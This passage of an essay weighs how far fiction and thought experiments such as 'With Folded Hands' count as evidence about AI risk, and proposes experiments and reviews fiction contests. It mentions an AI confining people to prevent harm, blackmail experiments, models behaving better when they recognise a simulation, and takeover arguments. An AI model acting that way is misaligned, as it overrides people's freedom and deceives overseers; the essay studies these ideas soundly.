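Philosophers also argue from invented cases, and few people accuse them of a fallacy. Nozick's experience machine, for example, tests the general claim that only the quality of our experiences matters. If we would refuse a machine that gave us perfect experiences, we have a reason to doubt that claim. The machine doesn't have to exist or be likely, because one possible counterexample is enough to cast doubt on a general claim.

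Some science fiction stories work as counterexamples. In Asimov's "Liar!", a robot that must not harm people finds that it will hurt a person whether or not it tells her the truth, so it can't obey its rule. This shows that the rule is incomplete, even if such conflicts are rare. "With Folded Hands" is a counterexample to the claim that a machine which always protects people from harm must be good for them.

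A story or thought experiment can't show how often the bad result would happen. That would take many real cases, or an argument about which conditions produce the result and how common those conditions are. Discussing the vivid scenarios in books by Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, one specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that a danger that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest one.

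Thought experiments have an advantage over most stories, because they contain few details and other people can change them one at a time. De Brigard could change what Mr. Smith says about life outside the machine, keep everything else the same, and compare the students' choices. Readers can't easily do this with a novel. Williamson's humanoids never break down, nobody can hack them and their surgery works, and it takes some effort to see which of these facts the ending depends on. But a long story can reveal consequences that a short example would miss. For example, a philosopher imagining a machine that prevents all harm might not notice that it would confiscate wooden blocks.

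Thought experiments can mislead too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called some of his colleagues' thought experiments "intuition pumps", because they lead people to a conclusion by drawing attention away from facts that would complicate it. Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about screenwriters.

### Taking the story out of "With Folded Hands"

One way to use a story without treating it as evidence is to remove everything that belongs only to the story and see whether a claim about the world is left. In "With Folded Hands", the robots can go, since a program that controlled doors, cars and bank accounts could confine people just as well. The planet Wing IV matters only because nobody can reach the central brain to change it. Sledge matters only because he made the brain impossible to correct. This leaves roughly the following claim:

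If a capable system gives great weight to preventing harm and little to people's freedom, and nobody can correct it, it will take more choices away from people as it becomes able to.

The story provides almost no evidence for this claim. The strength of a piece of evidence, in bits, depends on how much more likely we would be to see it if the claim were true:

bits = log₂ (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

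Williamson wrote the story because of the atomic bomb and his childhood in a crib, and he would have written it whether or not future computers were going to behave like humanoids. The story was therefore about equally likely to be written in either case, so it provides about zero bits of evidence (log₂ 1 = 0) about how those computers will behave.

Researchers could do better with an experiment that puts an AI model in charge of a simulated care home, tells it to keep the residents safe and gives it more power in each round. At first the model could only offer advice. Later it could lock doors, and finally it could change the residents' medication without asking. As in the toy example, only the rounds in which it could confine people would show how much weight it gave to freedom. Suppose a system with the humanoids' fault would confine residents in 90 percent of runs, and a system without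 it in 10 percent. One run that ended in confinement would then provide log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits of evidence for the fault. Someone who had given the fault a 10 percent chance should raise that to 50 percent.

A few runs in which the model did no harm would also be evidence against the fault, unless the model had recognised that the care home was simulated and behaved better because of that. Asking the model about its values would be less informative, as the experiment with the shipping charter showed.

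Human institutions also show that protectors can give too little weight to freedom. American nursing homes once commonly tied frail residents to their beds and chairs to prevent falls. Staff had a duty to prevent injuries, and they gave much less weight to a resident's wish to walk about. Researchers then found that the restraints did little to prevent serious injuries, and a 1987 federal law gave residents the right to refuse restraints used for the staff's convenience. The practice became much rarer. Legislators could overrule the nursing homes, but nobody could overrule the humanoids. Evidence about whether people will be able to correct AI systems therefore matters at least as much as evidence about what the systems value. The blackmail experiments are relevant here, although the researchers had left the models few alternatives.

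The claim also assumes that a system would follow its objective in a way its makers didn't intend. According to AISafety.info, some people consider this less likely now that language models seem to understand human intentions, and the field is still debating it. A commenter on a LessWrong post about communicating AI risk thought people should stop using examples of an AI that takes wishes too literally, like a genie, because there are better arguments for expecting a takeover. This objection doesn't refute the claim about freedom, because a system can understand exactly what people want and still give it little weight.

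Without a step like this, a story can support almost any conclusion. Jack Williamson thought his novel *The Humanoids* was a tragedy about brainwashing, but *Re-Envisioning Superintelligence using Generative AI and Science Fiction* (2025), a conference paper, draws on it and several other novels to propose that superintelligence could develop together with humanity through symbiosis and "creative play".

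### Attempts to write more useful fiction

Some organisations have tried to change which stories get written. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI and nuclear weapons, ran a contest for hopeful ones. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its work on futures, said in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". She argued that people can't prevent risks or steer towards good outcomes that they haven't imagined.

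The contest described on the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page offered up to $100,000 in prizes and attracted 144 teams from 44 countries. Each team had to describe the world of 2045, at least five years after the arrival of AI with human-level general abilities. Entries needed a timeline with two events and a statistic for every year from 2022, two accounts of a day in someone's life, and answers to a set of questions. The timeline sensibly addresses one weakness of fiction by making writers explain how the world got from the present to 2045. But the rules also required that there had been no major war or catastrophe and that the future looked bright, so the entries can show what a good outcome might look like but not how likely one is.

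A rule against dystopias doesn't necessarily exclude stories of machine custody. In one entry, a central AI distributes goods fairly to everyone. This is custody unless people could replace the AI if they came to dislike its idea of fairness, and a story about a day in the life of a satisfied citizen might never show whether they could.

The institute's later contest, *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), asked for warnings instead. It received more than 180 entries and awarded $70,000. The top prize went to Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom*, in which television writers have to make a superintelligence the villain of their next season. A new colleague with a background in machine learning makes them work out why and how it would oppose people. The film shows the conflict between a good story and a realistic one, and it has had more than half a million views. In "The Great Plan", another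 winner, a president announces a superintelligence's plan to an ecstatic crowd, and the people who have to carry it out are not allowed to ask what all the new data centres are for.

Other contests have followed the same approach on a smaller scale. *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners* reports between 33 and 40 submissions, depending on how one counts them, and about 21 more stories and scripts from a writing retreat. None of these projects appears to have published a test of whether its stories changed anyone's beliefs. Organisers can easily count entries and views. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* proposes a better measure, quality-adjusted minutes watched per dollar, but people can watch a film to the end and learn nothing.

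The most relevant measurement comes from an honours thesis by Tabi Ward, which she and her colleagues summarised in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. They had 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia read a short story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or an AI that designs chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Both versions raised concern, but the one about a victim raised it more, and readers found it more vivid. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI, was the only one the researchers hadn't based on a news report.

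Participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted, which could explain some of the rise in concern. The difference between the versions is better evidence. One person's misfortune caused more concern than statistics did, even though it tells a reader less about the size of a risk, and this confirms part of what Yudkowsky and Agar and Vilaça complain about. The researchers say they aren't judging whether more concern is good. They didn't measure how likely people thought the harms were, or anything about a takeover. A commenter doubted that the result applies to existential risks, where very specific stories can seem far-fetched.

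Anthropic has clearer results for the stories it used to train its models, and researchers can run similar experiments with people. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose simulating a future technology, randomly assigning participants to different versions of it and measuring their behavior. They acknowledge serious doubts about whether people would behave the same way in the real future.

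The method would suit the study of machine custody. Volunteers could play a long game for real money with an assistant that offers to take over one decision after another, and in some versions they could take the decisions back. Researchers would learn how many people hand over everything and how many notice when they can no longer change their minds. The results would be evidence about Aurora and the free trial, but not about what the humanoids would do next.
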